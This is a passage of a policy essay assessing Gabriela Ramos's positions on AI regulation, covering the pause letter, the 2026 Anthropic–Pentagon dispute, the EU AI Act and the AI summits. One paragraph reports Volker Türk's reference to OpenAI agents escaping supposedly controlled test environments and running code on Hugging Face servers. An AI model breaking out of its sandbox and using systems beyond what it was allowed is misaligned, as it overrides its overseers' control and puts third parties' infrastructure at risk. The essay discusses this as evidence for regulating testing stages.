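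No leading lab adopted the pause. At the Kyoto session, the moderator, Yves Poullet, said the pause letter had more than 35,000 signatures and asked other speakers whether a moratorium was a good and feasible solution. Ramos had recorded her video the day before because of the time difference, so she wasn't there to answer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports on a later Future of Life Institute letter, with over 50,000 signatories, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

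### The comparison with chemical and biological weapons

The second "myth" in the article is that nobody can regulate AI. Some people say it changes too fast and is already everywhere, and others say that if large companies hold back, somebody else will fill the gap. Ramos replied that people made the same claims about chemical and biological weapons, and that regulation "has generally worked" for those.

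Arms control has worked better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 created an inspection body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it. Inspection does not always prevent violations. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and its government later used chemical weapons, but inspectors could at least investigate.

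So the comparison shows that states can restrict a dangerous technology while distrusting one another. But it supports much stronger measures than hers. Both conventions are binding treaties, and the more successful one has inspectors, while the UNESCO Recommendation is not binding and has no inspections. The incentives also differ, because most armies could do without nerve gas, whereas generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy, according to an estimate Ramos quotes.

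Chemical factories are a closer parallel to AI than chemical weapons, because they turn dangerous substances into useful products. The treaty lets them operate, but requires declarations and allows inspections. An inspectorate could do much the same for the large data centres where companies train their most capable models, though it could do very little about a model that anyone can download and copy.

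The comparison also weakens her case against a pause. Probably the most common objection to pausing is that rivals would keep developing AI, and Ramos dismisses that kind of objection a few paragraphs after rejecting the pause.

### Her silence on frontier risk

Many supporters of the pause worried about frontier risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, including loss of human control over them. Ramos has said very little about this in public. In 2023, she came closest with her remark about surprised developers, from which she concluded that AI needs testing like any other major product.

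In the IGF video, she talked about bias, misinformation, privacy, jobs, copyright and the concentration of economic and cultural power. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. At the Paris Peace Forum in 2024, she warned that AI from a few countries would widen global inequality, according to GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos*. In her 2025 op-ed, she warned of a future of inequality, automated discrimination and weakened democracy.

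A long conversation in the same Indian journal, *Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (2025), doesn't touch on frontier risk either. In it, she admitted that "Maybe we're not yet governing the big global platforms." She proposed going ahead with whichever countries are willing, because nobody can force governments to do what they don't want to. This may work for national data protection laws, and she credited UNESCO's assessment with prompting a reform of Chile's, but it would not work for frontier models unless the willing countries included the United States and China.

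The notes to Oxford Policy Pod's *Shaping the AI we want* (2025) mention inclusion, human rights and Latin America's role, but not frontier risk. They summarise a 47-minute conversation in a few lines, so the subject may still have come up. In *Interview Of The Week*, Schenker quotes her as saying that "we can and must steer the AI revolution". That sounds confident about human control, but it is a campaign line from a candidate to lead UNESCO, so it is weak evidence of her view.

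She may think frontier risk is remote, less urgent than discrimination, or outside the job she held. Her public statements and current fellowships don't show which. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is an affiliate, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. Ramos was not on its list of individual signatories as of May 2026, but we can infer little about her views from this, since the organisers may never have approached her. They do use her work, citing the UNESCO Recommendation's stance against social scoring and mass surveillance as a red line that states have already accepted.

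Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has been much more direct. Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that Türk, speaking to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, shared the fear of people inside the AI industry that advanced systems could threaten humanity's existence. He asked the countries that host AI companies to agree on red lines and independent verification. He also attacked the "handful of men" with power over AI. His speech shows that a UN official can discuss existential risk alongside AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment, which are also Ramos's subjects.

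Türk's examples also show a gap in her proposals. He spoke of AI that escapes its testing environment, apparently referring to OpenAI agents that had broken out of supposedly controlled environments and run code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Other companies have reported similar incidents during testing. A licence required before sale would come too late to prevent this, as would the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems meet strict standards before they enter the market. Regulators would also have to supervise training and internal testing, the stages the pause letter targeted.

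## The 2026 article on Anthropic, the Pentagon and the AI summits

In the spring of 2026, Ramos wrote about a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted stricter limits on its product than the department did. *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* opens with this dispute and also contains her advice on procurement and small open models. Ramos writes that the government moved against Anthropic "earlier this month", meaning March, although The Jakarta Post ran the article on 7 April.

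### The dispute and the two lawsuits

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling, reports that in January defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon either.

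The government's reasons come largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

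The Pentagon's case was partly about reliability, a point Ramos leaves out. The concern is reasonable, and she has shared it. In 2022 she and Mazzucato wrote that states should not have to rely on companies for sensitive systems.

Anthropic sued in March. There are two cases because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, quotes Lin's finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

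On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security functions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

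On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, only the label under the 2018 law stands, because Lin struck down the other one.

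### Who should set the limits?

Ramos argues that when private companies have to insist on basic ethical limits, the systems meant to protect the public "have clearly failed". She says this holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic's motives. In her view, competition shapes what AI companies do, so a democracy should not depend on their good behaviour. She wants institutions and laws that remove the need to rely on it.

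Later events support Ramos's argument. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic. If a limit depends on one supplier's conscience, the customer can avoid it by switching suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, said that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

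The obvious reply to Ramos is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can veto some military uses of a widely used technology has political power for which it answers only to its owners.

Ramos can accept almost all of this, because she doesn't want companies to make these decisions either. She argues that somebody has to write the law that "any lawful use" refers to. An elected legislature could write it without giving Anthropic any say, and then the Pentagon's clause would be much less worrying.

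The reply also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, but labelling the supplier a security risk is quite different. Henderson wrote that the 2018 law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority answered that a clean break was quicker and more certain than examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

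Ramos slightly overstates her case when she says public systems have clearly failed, since a federal judge struck down one of the two labels about six months after the dispute began. But the judges ruled on procurement law, fair procedure and free speech. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the limits on those uses are still unsettled.

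Later in the year, the US government went from overriding one company's rules to endorsing rules that suited the whole industry. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen is a critic of the industry, but if this description is right, the commitment is almost exactly what the title of Ramos's article warns against.

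Two weeks earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing a plan to regulate the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Ramos published a criticism, *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, in Arab News on 16 September.

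In July she had written *Los gobiernos deben regular la IA, no ser sus dueños* ("Governments should regulate AI, not own it") with Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026) argue that only independent and proactive institutions, including regulators, can reduce the risks. They add that the US government, which influences the world market more than any other, has repeatedly been reluctant to regulate. Independence matters here because the government was also the customer in the Anthropic dispute, and a department that wants as few restrictions as possible is badly placed to decide which ones the public needs.

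### The laws she asks for

Ramos wants governments to pass four kinds of rule:

- AI systems should never have legal personhood.
- Nobody should extract data without consent.
- Mass surveillance should be illegal.
- Nobody should use AI for "profiling and political manipulation".

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and if an AI system were one too, its developer could argue that the system owed compensation for any harm, which would leave the victim suing software with no money. Ramos wants a human being or an institution always to be responsible.

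She calls a ban on legal personhood for AI one of the most consequential steps governments could take, which seems too strong. The European Parliament suggested a special legal status for advanced robots in 2017, but the European Commission did not take it up, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have already ruled out AI personhood by statute. A ban would therefore change little today, and it would not help divide the blame among the companies that train, adapt and use a model. It is still an easy precaution, since developers may be more tempted to blame their systems as those systems do more on their own.

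The ban on taking data without consent needs more work. Consent is only one of six grounds on which European data protection law lets an organisation use personal data. A tax office doesn't ask permission to process a tax return, and a hospital can't ask an unconscious patient. Ramos doesn't say whether she means personal data in general or the text and images that companies collect from the internet to train their models. If she means the second, a consent rule would change the industry a great deal, because no developer could ask everyone who has ever posted something.

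Her ban on mass surveillance goes further than Anthropic's contract, which protected only Americans. She would also have to decide on exceptions. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but allows it to search for a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack.

Read literally, the last ban covers all profiling, including the credit scores that banks use to decide on loans, but she more likely means profiling voters to manipulate them. The EU has restricted the targeting of online political advertising since October 2025, and Google and Meta stopped carrying such advertising there rather than comply. Their withdrawal removed some manipulation, but also a cheap way for small parties to reach voters.

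Two of these demands are already in the UNESCO Recommendation, which advises states not to give AI legal personality and opposes its use for mass surveillance. Ramos is therefore asking governments to turn parts of a text she oversaw into binding law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is her main example of how to do this. She calls it the most ambitious attempt so far, and answers critics who find it bureaucratic by saying that it "simply reaffirms" that technology is not above the law. She writes that high-risk AI systems should face the same scrutiny as medicines, which must meet safety standards before drug companies release them, and bridges, which builders must certify as sound.

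The Act is milder than this comparison suggests. Its high-risk category includes AI that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses borrowers. Unlike drug companies, which can't approve their own medicines, most developers of these systems check their own compliance, keep records and register the product. An outside body has to approve only some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. Ramos could use this to answer the charge that the Act is cumbersome, but it also means the Act doesn't provide the scrutiny she describes.

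Engineers have agreed methods for calculating what load a bridge can bear, but the technical standards for high-risk AI were still unfinished when companies were supposed to be preparing to meet them. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Many of them simply wanted lighter rules, but unfinished standards are hard to comply with. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, which suggests that state capacity is a problem in rich countries too.

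Ramos wrote that there was growing pressure on the Commission to delay the Act. In fact, the Commission had proposed a delay itself in November 2025. The Act applies in stages:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Commission's proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose (foundation) models | August 2025 | No change |
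| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | No change |
| Most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest |

The Commission proposed postponing the rules that Ramos compares with those for medicines and bridges. The duties that stayed on schedule apply to foundation models, and breaches have been punishable by fines since August 2026.

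Ramos opens her article with the Anthropic dispute, a military case, and then offers the AI Act as a model. The Act would not have settled that dispute, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) remarks in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not have taken this shape in Europe, but the exemption means the Act can't be the reason.

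### No call for a treaty

In her main articles on AI from 2022 to the spring of 2026, Ramos calls for national and regional law but never for a binding treaty. In the 2026 article she writes that not every country needs to confront Big Tech on the global stage, but that all must "put their own houses in order". This fits her 2025 proposal to proceed with whichever countries are willing. She doesn't mention the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024.

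This approach is sensible for most of her subjects. A country can ban discriminatory hiring software whether or not its neighbours do. The approach works much less well for autonomous weapons, because an army is unlikely to give them up if its rivals don't. Ramos's list of bans omits autonomous weapons, which were one of the two things Anthropic refused to allow.

Others at the UN have gone further. Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for legally binding rules on weapons that can kill without human involvement, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). Government experts are discussing such rules under an existing treaty on conventional weapons.

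### What the summits are for

Ramos thinks that governments now use the AI summits to announce investments and data-centre deals, when they could have used them to negotiate common rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she writes, the media focused on the money France had secured from Big Tech (France put the total from all investors at €109 billion) and paid less attention to public-interest projects such as Current AI, a fund for open and public AI. For her, the defining image of the 2026 summit in India was Prime Minister Narendra Modi surrounded by chief executives, including Amodei.

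She attributes this to competition between governments. Each wants AI companies to invest, so none wants to be the first to impose rules that might drive them away. Some evidence for this predates the Paris summit. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation of foundation models while the EU was finishing the AI Act. But they were mostly trying to protect European developers such as Mistral, so the desire for American investment wasn't the only reason governments were cautious.

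Her account of the India summit is not entirely consistent. Earlier in the article she writes that it showed "it is not too late to change course", then praises start-ups around the world that design systems for safe use and civil society groups that use AI against violence towards women and girls. Investments are also the first of the four "I's" she recommends to poorer countries, so on her own terms, whether an investment announcement is bad depends on what the government gives up to get it.

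Ramos says the summits were originally meant to foster co-operation on governing transformative technologies. The first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had a narrower purpose and dealt mainly with risks from frontier AI. At Seoul in 2024, leading companies signed safety commitments for their most capable models. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit".

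People who worry about extreme risk also think the summits have moved away from their purpose, but for a different reason. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to the security risks of fast-improving AI. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text contained too little on national security. Ramos doesn't mention frontier risk in her criticism. She would presumably have been pleased with a summit devoted to jobs, bias and public services if governments had agreed on rules there.

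There is good reason for the broader agenda. Most countries have no frontier lab and would have little to do at a meeting about testing frontier models, but AI will change their schools, hospitals and labour markets. However, such a broad summit makes it easy for each government to focus on the part it likes, which for nearly all of them is investment. It might be better to keep a small technical track on frontier models, with the countries that host them, alongside the larger meeting.

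### The G20 and the UN

Ramos has also looked to older institutions, such as the G20. In June 2025, while campaigning to lead UNESCO, she called it "the leading forum for international economic cooperation" and said she was convinced it could shape policy. She thought it promising that UNESCO's work on AI ethics was informing the G20's agenda under South Africa's presidency.

The G20 has one large advantage: the United States, China and India all belong to it. It also endorsed AI principles within weeks of the OECD in 2019. But it works by consensus, and its agreements are soft law. Her case for the G20 has weakened, at least for now, because the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and then took over the presidency for 2026 with reducing regulation among its priorities.

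The UN is open to nearly every state. In May 2024, while co-chairing the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, Ramos spoke at a governance day held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records that she and Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, wanted global governance to keep pace with the technology. She praised the event's "multi-stakeholder approach", in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. This is consistent with her later complaint about chief executives at the India summit, since companies can give evidence without setting the agenda. But she hasn't explained how a summit should keep those roles separate.

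The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A new scientific panel presented a preliminary report there that included evidence of human rights violations and harm to children and women. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI, an initiative on environmental transparency and a network to help countries build capacity. These measures cover several of Ramos's long-standing concerns. Hickok and colleagues count the UNESCO Recommendation and its readiness assessments among the foundations of the UN's work on AI.

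*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part in the dialogue. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want independent tests before companies release new systems, much as Ramos has since 2023. They also propose a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to attend, and a common safety baseline that draws on the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Seoul commitments. The baseline would be a reference for national rules, so each government would still have to write its own law and find the people to enforce it.
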